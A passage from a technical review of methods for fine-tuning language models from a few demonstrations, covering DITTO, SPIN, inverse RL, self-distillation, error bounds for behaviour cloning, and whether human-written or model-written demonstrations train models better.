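The judge is fairly reliable. It correctly distinguished a student's real text from another student's text on the same topic about 82% of the time.

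A study with 16 people avoids this problem because the people who wrote the demonstrations also judged the results. Each participant chose four email-writing tasks and wrote two demonstrations each for two of them, often by editing a GPT-4 draft. They then compared emails for the other two tasks without knowing which method had produced them. DITTO won 68.8% of its comparisons, SFT 55.5%, and GPT-4 with the demonstrations in its prompt 51.6%. GPT-4 with a prompt that the participant had written and refined won 46.9%, and GPT-4 with neither the demonstrations nor the refined prompt won 27.3%.

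Each method appeared in 128 of the 320 judgements. DITTO won 88 of its comparisons and SFT won 71. The participants' own prompts scored low even though many of the participants were PhD students who knew how to prompt language models, which suggests that they could show what they wanted more easily than describe it.

### What limits overfitting

Shaikh and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time and repeated the test on CMCC:

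| Version of DITTO | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Complete | 70.1% |
| No pairs of newer and older responses | 68.1% |
| No pairs of demonstrations and older responses | 63.6% |
| Responses sampled only at the start | 57.3% |
| Reference updated in each round, as in SPIN | 45.8% |

Keeping the reference model fixed mattered most. DPO gives a pair the weight 1 / (1 + e^g), where g is the difference between the two implicit rewards. For example, training might raise the log-probability of a 500-token demonstration by 30 relative to the reference and lower that of an equally long response by 30, a change of only about 6% in the probability of each token. With DITTO's β of 0.05, g is then 3, and the pair's weight has fallen from 50% to 5%. If the reference stays fixed, the pair has little further effect. If the current model becomes the reference, g returns to zero and the weight to 50%, so training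 again raises the probability of the demonstration and lowers that of the response. Updating the reference in this way may also explain why SPIN did worse than plain SFT here.

The 12.8-point loss from sampling only once is harder to interpret. Without later rounds, there are no older responses to add, so this version also lacks the other two kinds of pairs. Removing those separately lowered performance by 6.5 and 2.0 points. If the effects add up, outdated responses account for only about 4 points of the loss.

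Using more responses per demonstration also helped. Ten responses gave a 21% relative increase in win rate over two, but more than ten added little. Four rounds were better than one, but performance declined after six, so DITTO delays overfitting but does not prevent it.

The gains from additional demonstrations shrank after the third. Compared with one demonstration, two raised the win rate by 5%, three by 11.9%, and all seven by 15.4%, again in relative terms. A single email may already show the most obvious features of a style. Alternatively, GPT-4 may detect little beyond those features, in which case the test would not measure what the model learned from the later texts. Authors whose texts were more alike also tended to benefit more from DITTO (a correlation of 0.42).

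The starting model has to be able to follow instructions. When the researchers used a Mistral model that had only been pretrained, SFT on the demonstrations won 10.4% of comparisons against DITTO, and putting the demonstrations in the prompt won 9.4%. They suspect that a handful of texts can't teach a model both to follow instructions and to write like one person. However, they don't report running DITTO itself from the pretrained model.

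Training with DITTO on seven demonstrations took about 15 minutes, compared with two minutes for SFT. It also caused forgetting: after training on one student's texts, the model solved 13% of the HumanEval programming problems, down from 31%, and sometimes refused to write code. Because the training changed only a LoRA adapter, the researchers could switch the adapter off for unrelated requests. When they used the original model to determine when to do so, the score returned to 31%.

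### Are demonstrations worth ten times as many preferences?

Shaikh and colleagues also report that, for an individual, demonstrations are an order of magnitude more sample-efficient than preference pairs. To test this, one of the researchers wrote four demonstrations and labelled 500 pairs of Mistral's outputs. DPO on these pairs never came close to matching DITTO's performance. When the pairs instead came from a model first trained with SFT on the demonstrations, DPO still needed more than 500 pairs to match DITTO.

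The first result is easy to explain. The demonstrations were jokey messages about an ice cream outing and short notices about a cancelled seminar. If both of Mistral's emails are formal, choosing the less formal one is weak evidence of how the person would have written it.

The size of the advantage is much less certain. By count, the ratio of 500 pairs to four texts is at least 125, not ten. But if writing an email takes five minutes and choosing between two takes 15 seconds, the four demonstrations take 20 minutes and the 500 choices take about two hours, a ratio of about six.

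The evidence comes from one person, who knew the purpose of the test, and each win rate is based on only 20 pairs of outputs. With so few pairs, two equally good models would often differ by several wins. DITTO also sampled new responses during training, while DPO used a fixed set of pairs. This may explain part of the gap, since DITTO lost 12.8 points on CMCC when it sampled only once. The model that needed more than 500 pairs had already learned from the demonstrations, so its result concerns what preferences add to demonstrations. The experiment supports asking a person for a few texts before collecting preferences, but it doesn't establish how many preference pairs would replace a demonstration.

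### When DITTO could exceed its demonstrator

SFT can at best reproduce the demonstrator. Shaikh and colleagues prove that DITTO can do better under a certain condition. Let r be the reward that the person really cares about, and J the highest value that any policy can reach on the usual objective with a KL penalty. If π_opt is the policy that reaches J, then the trained model's average reward is

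J − β D_KL(π_θ‖π_opt) + β D_KL(π_θ‖π_ref)

The model outperforms the demonstrator if this is higher than the average reward of the demonstrations, so the best policy must be good enough and the trained model must be close enough to it.

If the demonstrations have an average reward of 0.60, J is 0.70 and β is 0.05, then a trained model whose divergence is 4 from the best policy and 3 from the reference has an average reward of 0.70 − (0.05 × 4) + (0.05 × 3) = 0.65, which is higher than the demonstrator's. If its divergence from the best policy is 6 and its divergence from the reference is still 3, its average reward is 0.55, which is lower than the demonstrator's.

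A developer can't check this condition, because the true reward and the best policy are unknown. It also conflicts with Shaikh and colleagues' derivation of DITTO, which assumes that the expert's policy has the highest possible expected reward. If that were true, no model could beat the expert on average. The condition can hold only for an imperfect demonstrator, such as someone who writes in a hurry.

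Nine tenths of the training pairs rank a demonstration above a response, however good the response is, so they train the model to match the demonstrations. The remaining tenth rank newer responses above older ones. Only these pairs could help the model surpass the demonstrator, by continuing a trend of improvement, but none of the experiments tests whether this happens.

### Putting the demonstrations in the prompt

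In the author test, DITTO clearly beat the same Mistral model prompted with the author's texts. But users can often prompt a much stronger model than they could train. *Tuning-Free Personalized Alignment via Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning* (Cho, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) compared DITTO on Mistral 7B with prompting on two such models, again using seven texts per author from CMCC and CCAT.

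They also tested a more elaborate prompt, called TICL. The model tries to write one of the author's texts, compares its attempt with the original and explains how the style differs. The failed attempt and the explanation are then added to the prompt as an example of what to avoid. Like DITTO, TICL uses the model's own responses, but it does not change the model's weights.

| Win rate against DITTO on Mistral 7B | CMCC | CCAT |
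|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, author's texts in the prompt | 42.5% | 76.5% |
| GPT-4o, TICL | 53.0% | 82.5% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, author's texts in the prompt | 74.0% | 86.5% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, TICL | 79.5% | 91.5% |

Just including the texts in the prompt beat DITTO in three of four cases. The models differ greatly in size, so this doesn't show that prompting is better than training when the model is the same. Cho and colleagues also suspect that Claude had seen some of the CCAT articles in pretraining. TICL did poorly on Mistral 7B and GPT-4o mini, which kept imitating the failed attempts. Still, for a user choosing between a small trained model and a large prompted one, the results favour the large one.

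GPT-4o, used as the judge, rated texts Claude generated with TICL as closer to the author's style than the author's own texts in 54.5% of comparisons on CMCC and 57.0% on CCAT. Perfect imitation should give about 50%, so a higher rate may mean that Claude exaggerates the features GPT-4o uses to judge style.

*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) compared prompting and fine-tuning for general instruction following, using the same pretrained models and the same examples. It built on URIAL, a prompt from *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) that contains three carefully written answers and a set of rules. GPT-4 graded the responses on MT-Bench, which asks an opening question and then a follow-up.

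On the opening questions, Mistral-7B did about equally well with prompting and fine-tuning up to 50 examples, after which only fine-tuning kept improving. With Llama-3.1-8B, prompting was better from 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 examples to catch up. For both models, the benefit of adding examples to the prompt levelled off after 10 to 30.

Some of the apparent gain from examples came from the sampling settings. With URIAL's settings, pretrained Mistral-7B scored 6.52 out of 10 with no examples, and adding URIAL's three examples raised the score only to 6.99.

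Fine-tuning was clearly better than prompting on the follow-up questions. Every example was a single exchange, and adding more of them to the prompt eventually made the models worse at follow-ups than they were with no examples. Extending the three URIAL examples to two exchanges each raised Llama's follow-up score from 5.31 to 6.44, much as 30 dialogues had helped LIMA. A model seems to copy the form of examples in its prompt more rigidly than the form of examples it was trained on.

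The content of the examples also matters. With six examples in Llama's prompt, pairing each answer with the next question cut the score from 7.81 to 2.13. Removing the questions but keeping the answers lowered it only to 6.98.

Work from 2026 also finds that adding examples to a prompt soon stops helping. *Weightless Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested prompts with up to 20 excerpts of an author's writing and got the best imitations with five. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, found a similar trade-off with expert feedback instead of demonstrations. They used the feedback to build a substitute for the expert to score responses during training. For Claude Haiku 4.5, a substitute that only had the feedback in its prompt recovered up to 35% of the performance with 30 times fewer expert samples. A fine-tuned substitute recovered all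 of the performance, but reduced the number of expert samples only tenfold.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on books by 30 living authors to imitate their writing, which took on average 583 times as many tokens as prompting. But a fine-tuned model doesn't need examples in the prompt, which make every request longer and slower.

### Training a model to match itself with the demonstration in view

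Self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT) tries to turn the effect of a good prompt into a lasting change in the weights. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use one model in two roles. The teacher sees the prompt x and its demonstration c, with an instruction to give a response of its own. The student sees only x. The student writes a response, and training moves its probabilities at each token towards the teacher's. The objective is to minimise

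D_KL(π_θ(·|x) ‖ π(·|x, c))

Because the student writes the text, the teacher can show it how to continue after a mistake.

The method's implicit reward is log π(y|x, c) − log π(y|x), where c is the demonstration. If adding the demonstration to the context raises the student's probability for a token from 0.1 to 0.4, the reward for that token is 1.39. Self-Rewarding PPO also uses a log-ratio between two versions of a model, but its better version has been trained with SFT, while the better version in this method only has the demonstration in its context.

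SDFT therefore depends on how well the model learns from its prompt. On a tool-use task, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of the problems without the demonstration and 100% with it, which is not surprising because the demonstration contains the answer. More informatively, the teacher stayed closer to the original model than the SFT model did, with a KL divergence of 0.68 against 1.26. According to *RL's Razor*, which has the same lead author, a smaller divergence should mean less forgetting, and SDFT did preserve the model's other abilities better than SFT.

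Models trained with SDFT also learned more than those trained with SFT in several tests. After training on questions about natural disasters in 2025, the SDFT model answered 89% of new questions fully correctly, compared with 80% for the SFT model. On questions that used the same facts indirectly, the scores were 98% and 80%. The gap was larger for Olmo-3-7B-Think, a reasoning model, when the medical demonstrations contained answers without reasoning. SFT lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5% and shortened its responses by almost a third, whereas SDFT raised its accuracy to 43.7%. The SDFT teacher still reasoned at length after reading a short answer, so the student continued to do so.

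The benefit of SDFT depends on model size. On science questions, SDFT was worse than SFT with a 3-billion-parameter model, four points better with 7 billion and seven points better with 14 billion. SDFT takes about four times as long as SFT. The student also sometimes picks up phrases such as "Based on the text", although it isn't given any such text. Shenfeld and colleagues suppress these phrases by ignoring the loss on the first few tokens.

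*Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) identifies a further weakness, proving that moving towards a better teacher can make the student worse. Suppose a good answer is worth 1, a mediocre one 0.5 and a bad one 0. The student gives these answers 1%, 49.5% and 49.5% of the time, for an average of 0.26. The teacher gives them 40%, 20% and 40% of the time, for an average of 0.50. Because the student rarely gives the good answer, a small step towards the teacher mostly replaces mediocre answers with bad ones, and the student's average falls.

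*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) found that self-distilled models gave less varied answers than models trained with reinforcement learning. The teacher in these experiments saw a correct response the model itself had written, which reinforced the model's existing habits. A human-written demonstration might reinforce them less. Shenfeld and colleagues saw no such loss of variety. Their model still outperformed SFT when each had up to 128 attempts per problem.

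Evidence on forgetting also conflicts. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, studied SDPO, a related method whose teacher sees feedback. They trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn. After the first stage, SDPO reached 56.4% in mathematics, compared with 44.7% for reinforcement learning. By the end, SDPO had fallen to 34.4% in mathematics, while reinforcement learning finished above the starting model in every category. The speed at which the teacher's weights followed the student's also mattered, and the model collapsed after the third stage in the version that updated the teacher fastest.

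All of this concerns datasets much larger than seven texts; the medical set had about 20,000 examples. With so many prompts, Shenfeld and colleagues gained almost nothing from sampling more than one response for each, whereas DITTO benefited from sampling ten.

The teacher may be the main obstacle to learning a personal style with SDFT. On both CMCC and CCAT, Mistral 7B imitated an author less well with the author's texts in its prompt than after plain SFT. A student that learned to match such a teacher would probably keep many of the stock phrases that the demonstrations were meant to remove. The SDFT teacher would have more help than Mistral had in that test, though, because it would see the author's answer to the same prompt. Larger models also make better teachers.

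## Whether any objective can extract more than likelihood from the same data

SPIN and IRL with an unrestricted reward have the same ideal solution as SFT, a model that answers exactly as the demonstrator does. Yet in several experiments both methods did better than SFT when trained on the same demonstrations. The model's own samples contain no new information about the demonstrator, so any advantage must come from how training uses the demonstrations or from something the developer adds to them.

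### Why fresh samples cancel out

IRFT, the self-play method derived from IRL, raises the log-probability of a demonstration y and lowers that of a sample ỹ from the current model. The reference model is fixed, so it drops out of the gradient, leaving

∇ log π_θ(y|x) − ∇ log π_θ(ỹ|x)

The first term is the ordinary SFT update. To find the average effect of the second, weight each possible sample by its probability and use the fact that ∇ log π equals ∇π / π:

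Σ_ỹ π_θ(ỹ|x) ∇ log π_θ(ỹ|x) = Σ_ỹ ∇π_θ(ỹ|x) = ∇ Σ_ỹ π_θ(ỹ|x) = ∇1 = 0

The probabilities add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero and the expected update is the same as in SFT. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove this in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* for a version of SPIN that has no logistic function and draws a new sample for every update. The proof requires no assumptions about the model or the amount of data. They point out that the second term amounts to reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for every response, which doesn't change the model in expectation.

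Suppose the model opens an answer with "Yes" 50% of the time. A sample that opens with "Yes" lowers the score of that token by 0.5, and any other sample raises it by 0.5. Both are equally likely, so the average change is zero. But each sample still moves the score, which makes the updates noisier than those of SFT. Generating the samples also takes time.

In practice, SPIN uses a logistic loss and samples drawn at the start of each round. The first update of each round is still, in expectation, the SFT update multiplied by λ/2, because the samples come from the current model and every pair has a weight of 1/2. The two methods diverge only in later updates.

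### Where a difference can come from

Once training has begun, the samples come from an older model and no longer cancel out. Suppose the demonstrator gives one of two responses 90% of the time, the old model gave it 50% of the time, and the current model gives it with probability p. SFT raises this response's score by 0.9 − p, so p stops rising at 90%. Without the logistic function, training against the old samples raises the score by 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 whatever p is, so p keeps rising past 90% until the developer generates new samples. The logistic function slows this rise by giving less weight to pairs that the model already separates well.

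Neither effect adds information, but both change the path that training takes. This matters with a small dataset because developers usually stop long before the exact optimum, where the model would have memorised the demonstrations. The result is hard to predict in general, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear what the policy converges to under IRFT.

The choice of loss also affects how imperfect models rank in training. According to Li, Zhang and colleagues, SPIN with its logistic function minimises a KL divergence. Without the function, but with a limit on the reward, it minimises the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. Both measures are zero only when the model matches the demonstrator, so the target is the same. But if the data contain a single response, to which the model gives probability p, the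 KL divergence from the data to the model is −log p and the total variation distance is 1 − p. Raising p from 0.01 to 0.02 lowers the KL divergence by 0.69 and the total variation distance by only 0.01. SFT differs in the same way from dynamic fine-tuning, which largely ignores improbable tokens.

This account of SPIN without the logistic function is compatible with the proof that this version of SPIN equals SFT. Swamy and colleagues consider a single update with fresh samples, while Li, Zhang and colleagues assume that a separate scorer first finds the best reward within its limit.

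Some methods use more than the demonstrations. Self-Rewarding PPO trained on additional prompts, and PARED used a larger model's scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, so their results don't show that a better objective can extract more from the same data.

### What a limit on the reward adds

Li and colleagues give a toy example with three possible responses, where the dataset contains only the third. SFT puts all the probability on that response. IRL with the reward limited to β gives it 58% and each of the other two 1 / (2 + e), or 21%. The paper prints the numerator as 2, which must be a mistake, since the three probabilities would then add up to 1.42.

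Li and colleagues see an advantage in keeping some probability on the unseen responses, because there were probably good reasons for the pretrained model to assign it. Whether this helps depends on the demonstrator. If the demonstrator would give all three responses equally often, the KL divergence from the demonstrator to the limited solution is 0.12, while for SFT it is infinite. If the demonstrator would only ever give the third response, SFT is exactly right and the limited solution has a divergence of 0.55. We can't tell these cases apart from a single demonstration, so the limit reflects the developer's prior belief that the reference model is worth preserving.

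Early stopping can build the same belief into SFT. In this example, each SFT update lowers the scores of the two unseen responses equally, so stopping when the third response reaches 58% gives exactly the same distribution as IRL. A fair test of a limited reward would therefore compare it with SFT stopped at a well-chosen point.

### Response length and compounding errors

An older argument for going beyond behaviour cloning is that errors compound in long responses. A response ten times as long gives the model ten times as many chances to make an error, and if the model never recovers, each error can spoil up to ten times as much text. The classical bound on the error of behaviour cloning therefore grows with the square of the response length.

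The classical remedy is to let the expert correct the learner's own attempts. In DAgger, the best-known algorithm of this kind, the learner acts and the expert gives the action it would have taken at each step. If a single mistake does little harm once the expert takes over, the error bound grows only in proportion to the length of the sequence.

SPIN and IRL use the model's own responses in training. Sun expects this to reduce the problem, but no expert marks where those responses went wrong.

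Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, question whether ordinary behaviour cloning has the problem in the first place. The classical analysis assumes that training minimises the share of wrong actions, whereas SFT minimises the negative log-probability of the expert's actions. For a deterministic expert, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ

expert's average reward − model's average reward ≤ 8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n

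where R is the highest possible total reward for one response, |Π| is the number of policies the model can represent, and n is the number of demonstrations. The length of the response doesn't appear.

The proof considers whole responses. The expert and the model write the same text until they first disagree, so the probability that they ever disagree is the same whether one follows the expert's text or the model's. A low loss on the demonstrations therefore means that disagreement is also unlikely in the model's own text, and a disagreement lowers the reward by at most R. For example, if the model disagrees with the expert on 0.01% of tokens, the probability of at least one disagreement in 1,000 tokens is 9.5%. If a user grades the whole response from 0 to 1, this lowers the expected grade by at most 0.095, even if everything after the first disagreement is worthless.

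Length can still enter the bound indirectly, through R and |Π|:

| Growth of the bound with response length | Same weights at every position | Separate policy for each position |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward has a fixed limit | None | Proportional to length |
| Every token can earn up to 1 | Proportional to length | Proportional to length squared |

The top left cell best describes language models, because they use the same weights at every position and people usually judge a response as a whole.

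The other conditions are harder to meet. The model must be able to represent the expert's policy exactly, a condition known as realisability. If it cannot, the error may again grow with length, depending on how one measures the mismatch. The expert must also be deterministic, but a person may answer the same question in many ways. For experts who vary their answers, Foster and colleagues prove a weaker bound in which the error shrinks with the square root of the number of demonstrations, so halving it can take four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. They also show that no algorithm can improve on these rates for every class of policies, even with corrections from the expert.

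Corrections can still help in particular cases. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step task in which the expert's first action follows a very complicated pattern, but any mistake is easy to repair at the second step. A learner with only demonstrations needs many of them to imitate the first step. With DAgger, it can give up on imitating that step and quickly learn the repair.

The experiments partly support the theory. When neural networks imitated a simulated walking robot and a player of an Atari game, the error didn't grow significantly with the length of the task. It did grow in the test closest to language, which was to close a sequence of open brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the expert, which needs a more complex network for longer sequences, and the size of the expert's weights is consistent with that. But much human writing may also require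 a more complex network as it gets longer, since a long argument takes more planning than a short one.

The bound also can't predict the error of a real model. A single LoRA adapter with 262,000 trainable 32-bit numbers can represent so many policies that log |Π| is about 5.8 million, so the bound would be useful only with more than 46 million demonstrations. The bound still weakens the case for using self-play to fix compounding errors, because SFT may suffer from them less than the classical analysis implies.

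### Checking can be easier than generating

Swamy and colleagues also ask why reinforcement learning with a learned reward model tends to work better than training directly on the same preference pairs. They prove that the two procedures give the same policy if training finds the exact optimum and the reward model can express the same scores as the policy's log-probabilities. Suppose judges prefer one of two responses 80% of the time. A reward model fitted to their choices scores that response ln 4 higher, and the best policy for that reward plus an entropy bonus produces it four times as often as the other. Fitting the policy directly to the preferences gives the same four-to-one odds.

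They then tested this on summaries of forum posts, with Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained one model with DPO on about 93,000 preference pairs. For the other, they trained a reward model on the same pairs, used the policy to generate 25 summaries of each post, and ran DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring summaries of each post. Both methods started from the same SFT model and used the same optimiser and number of updates. GPT-4o preferred the summaries from the reward-model method by 10 to 12 points, and this lead stayed roughly constant when the researchers reduced the number of preference pairs.

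Their explanation is a generation-verification gap, meaning that it is easier to recognise a good response than to write one. For example, a person can check that a route through a maze reaches the goal without crossing a wall, even if they could not have worked out which way to turn at each point. If the rule for checking is simple, a reward model can learn it from fewer examples. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are best for some simple rule, which is a much smaller set than all policies.

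Several other explanations are less convincing. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the win rate, which suggests that extra samples don't help merely by making optimisation easier. The advantage of reward models remained when all the preference pairs came from one model, which suggests that it doesn't come only from more varied data. Samples from the current model can't supply new information about the judges, because their labels come from a reward model trained on the old pairs.

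If a generation-verification gap explains the reward model's advantage, the model should also stop helping when checking a summary is about as hard as writing one. Swamy and colleagues tested two such cases. They first limited the summaries to two words, so that writing one was hardly more complex than checking one, and the advantage shrank to about one point at most. They then judged ordinary summaries by their word overlap with a human-written reference, which can't be measured without knowing the reference for each post. The reward model gave no advantage in this second case.

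These results have other possible explanations. Two-word summaries may leave little room for improvement. In the second test, the reward model had to predict what an unseen reference contained, so it may have ranked the summaries badly. More convincingly, a reward model much smaller than the policy chose among the policy's summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, which suggests that checking summaries is fairly simple.

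None of these experiments used demonstrations. Swamy and colleagues expect the argument to apply to them too, and cite work on inverse reinforcement learning, including Sun and van der Schaar's, as consistent with it. But demonstrations show a reward model only what the demonstrator writes, without the comparisons in preference pairs that show what makes one response better than another. A reward model trained to distinguish demonstrations from the model's responses may therefore learn a simple rule about length or an opening phrase.

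The argument also gives little support to SPIN. Its implicit reward consists of the policy's own token probabilities, each of which must reflect all the ways the text could continue, so learning the reward is as hard as learning the policy. In the summary experiments, rewards of this kind predicted held-out preferences less accurately than an ordinary reward model that scored the whole text. If the explanation is correct, a separate, simple reward is more likely than self-play to make good use of few demonstrations. This would fit the results in which SPIN did no better than well-tuned SFT, although those experiments weren't designed to test the explanation.

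### When many answers are correct

A mathematics problem can have millions of correct solutions that differ in method, wording or punctuation, but a user needs only one. In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore argue that SFT uses the wrong objective for such tasks. It trains a model to match how often the demonstrator gives each correct solution, which can be far harder than producing one correct solution.

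They compare two assumptions about what the learner knows in advance. The usual one is that the demonstrator belongs to a known class of policies, Π. Theirs is that the rule for correctness belongs to a known class of reward functions, 𝓡, and that the demonstrator may choose among correct answers in any way at all. For a demonstrator who is always correct, the error after n demonstrations is, up to a constant factor:

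| What the learner knows in advance | Maximum likelihood | Joshi and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| The demonstrator is one of \|Π\| policies | log \|Π\| / n | log \|Π\| / n |
| The correctness rule is one of \|𝓡\| rules | May not learn | log \|𝓡\| / n |

Knowing the class of rules is a weaker assumption than knowing the class of demonstrators. Suppose there are 100 questions with ten correct answers each. For each question, a demonstrator might use any of the 1,023 non-empty subsets of the correct answers. Even if every demonstrator chooses evenly among the answers in each subset they use, about 10³⁰¹ different demonstrators are compatible with a single correctness rule. Conversely, any class of demonstrators yields a class of rules that is no larger, because each demonstrator defines a rule that counts as correct whatever that demonstrator might write.

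Maximizing likelihood can produce a policy that fails on new questions. Suppose there are two candidate rules, a strict one under which an answer is correct only if it cites a source, and a lenient one under which every answer is correct. The strict rule is true, so every demonstration cites a source. All the demonstrations satisfy both rules, and none shows a wrong answer that would rule out the lenient one. A policy that reproduces every demonstration but never cites a source on new questions is allowed under the lenient rule and has the highest possible likelihood, but its new answers are all wrong. A learner that considers both rules can give answers that satisfy both, so it will always be correct.

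The method of Joshi and colleagues goes through the demonstrations once and resembles an algorithm that Syed and Schapire published in 2007. Its guarantee doesn't depend on how many answers are possible or how many are correct. If the demonstrator is always correct, the bound on the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, while the older bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Ignoring constants and taking log |𝓡| to be 10, an error of 1% requires 1,000 demonstrations under the newer bound and 100,000 under the older one. This advantage diminishes as the demonstrator makes more mistakes. The method is also only guaranteed to come close to the demonstrator. Shaikh and colleagues needed a further condition about the best possible policy to prove that DITTO could do better than its demonstrator.

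### Which assumptions fit language models

Foster and colleagues assume that the model can represent the demonstrator, while Joshi and colleagues assume that the learner can represent the rule for correctness. Foster and colleagues' assumption is most plausible when another language model wrote the demonstrations, especially one with a similar architecture. A human writer draws on experiences and intentions that may have no counterpart in the model, so SFT will at best approximate the writer.

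The second assumption suits mathematics and programming, where a fairly short procedure can often check an answer and many answers pass. It suits a person's style much less well, because the frequencies that Joshi and colleagues want to ignore are part of what the model should learn. An author who opens one email in ten with a joke writes differently from one who opens every email that way. A rule that recognises an author's writing might also be about as complex as a model that produces it, in which case learning the rule first would help little.

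Both theories leave out pretraining. The policy that cites sources only in its training answers is possible in theory, but a pretrained network would be unlikely to learn it. After training on a few hundred answers with sources, the network would probably generalise and cite sources on new questions too. Joshi and colleagues show that maximising likelihood doesn't guarantee correct answers, so in practice SFT relies on the network to generalise this way.

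The theories do indicate that a reward must come from a small enough set of possible rewards to reduce the need for demonstrations. PARED's discriminator has 44 weights and a constant, so with 32 bits for each, the logarithm of the number of possible rewards is about 1,000. For the LoRA adapter it was 5.8 million. Divided by 500 demonstrations, these figures give 2 and about 11,600. Both are too large to guarantee anything for a reward between 0 and 1, and PARED's features include another model's judgements, which the count leaves out. A few thousand more demonstrations could still give a useful guarantee for the discriminator, but not for the adapter. SPIN's implicit reward has as many trainable parameters as the policy, so this way of counting gives no reason to expect SPIN to need fewer demonstrations than SFT.

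## What human-written responses add over model-written ones

### Who wrote the demonstrations

The word "demonstration" suggests a person showing how to do a task well. In most of the experiments on alternatives to SFT, another language model wrote the responses:

| Demonstrations | Methods trained on them | Authors of the responses |
|---|---|---|
| UltraChat | SPIN, IRFT, T-SPIN, SPIF | OpenAI models |
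| UltraFeedback | GEM | Language models |
| Anthropic-HH, preferred responses | RFT | Language models, with people choosing the better of two |
| Answers for adults and children | PARED | GPT-5.1 |
| TULU-v2-mix | Self-Rewarding PPO | People and models |
| Emails, essays and news articles | DITTO | Students and journalists |

The papers don't always make clear whether humans or models wrote the demonstrations. Wiliński and colleagues titled their paper *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, but PARED imitated other language models. Zhang and colleagues present Self-Rewarding PPO as a way to learn from human-annotated demonstrations, though their definition of an expert includes AI systems.

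These methods' gains over SFT came mostly from learning from other models, and may not carry over to human text. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) used human replies from Reddit and Stack Exchange. These averaged 104 and 126 words, while replies from instruction-tuned models averaged 202 and 287. A discriminator could separate the two groups fairly well by length alone, so a method that rewards resemblance to human demonstrations might mainly teach a model to write shorter replies. DITTO learned from real authors, but its tests measured how closely a model matched an author's style rather than how useful its answers were.

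### Human and model answers to the same prompts

*Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta's developers got notably better results when they set aside millions of examples from outside datasets and used several thousand better ones from their own annotators. They stopped collecting demonstrations at 27,540. When they examined 180 examples by hand, the fine-tuned model's answers were often as good as the annotators', so they shifted their effort to pairwise judgements and collected more than 1.4 million.

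The demonstrations may still have been necessary, since the model could write such answers partly because it had learned from them. Meta's developers also found that data from different annotation companies produced markedly different models, so human authorship alone didn't guarantee quality.

Ren, Wu and Liu (2024) compared human-written and model-written responses more directly in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*. They used five datasets with full solutions or explanations written by people, and had GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer the same questions. They then fine-tuned instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-2-13B on each set of responses.

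| Accuracy after training on | Demonstrations | Mistral, human answers | Mistral, GPT-4 answers | Llama, human answers | Llama, GPT-4 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (word problems) | 1,000 | 43.4% | 59.7% | 36.4% | 42.8% |
| MATH (algebra) | 1,000 | 20.6% | 30.2% | 12.6% | 15.0% |
| ECQA (common sense) | 1,000 | 68.0% | 72.2% | 63.1% | 65.6% |
| MBPP (programming) | 374 | 27.6% | 35.4% | 20.0% | 20.2% |
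| HumanEval (programming) | 82 | 32.3% | 36.6% | 14.6% | 15.9% |

Claude's answers gave similar results. Across both teachers, model-written answers did better than human-written ones in 19 of 20 comparisons, although some of the margins were tiny. The models learned very little from the human solutions to the mathematics problems. Mistral scored 41.3% on GSM8K before any training, and 1,000 human solutions added only about two points.

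Training on human answers also caused more forgetting in some cases. Llama solved 35.0% of the GSM8K problems before training. After training on human explanations of common-sense questions, it solved 13.2%, but after training on GPT-4's explanations it solved 37.9%.

These results apply to 2023 models and to questions with a definite answer. The human solutions came from existing benchmarks, whose writers were not trying to produce the best possible training examples for a language model. Human solutions that spelled out every step might have worked better.

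*MolmoWeb* (2026) reports a similar result for web agents, models that operate websites by clicking, typing and scrolling. Agents learned more from synthetic recordings than from human recordings of the same tasks. Including human recordings in the full training mixture also helped little, and noise may be one reason. People scrolled by varying amounts, whereas every scroll in the synthetic recordings covered the full height of the window. A model trained to imitate people has to fit this variation even when it doesn't affect the task.

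### Why familiar text is easier to learn from

Ren and colleagues attribute much of the advantage of model-written answers to familiarity, which they measure by the learner's perplexity on the answers before training. Model-written answers were much more predictable than human ones for both learners. This may be because language models learn from overlapping pretraining data and so write similarly.

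A rough example shows why this could matter. SFT raises the score of each demonstrated token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. Suppose a solution has 10 tokens that determine the method, each with a probability of 0.3, and 90 tokens of ordinary wording. The method tokens then receive a total push of 7. The wording tokens receive 9 if each has a probability of 0.9, as they might in model-written text, but 36 if each has a probability of 0.6. In the second case, the method's share of the push falls from 44% to 16%, although the solution is the same. The larger push on wording also moves the model further from its starting point, which *RL's Razor* links to forgetting.

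Model-written answers are often also longer and more detailed, so Ren and colleagues tried to separate the effect of detail from that of familiarity. For the algebra problems, human solutions averaged 162 tokens and GPT-4's averaged 327. When they asked GPT-4 for step-by-step solutions of about 452 tokens, Mistral's accuracy fell from 30.2% to 23.9%, so extra detail alone evidently doesn't explain the advantage of model-written answers.

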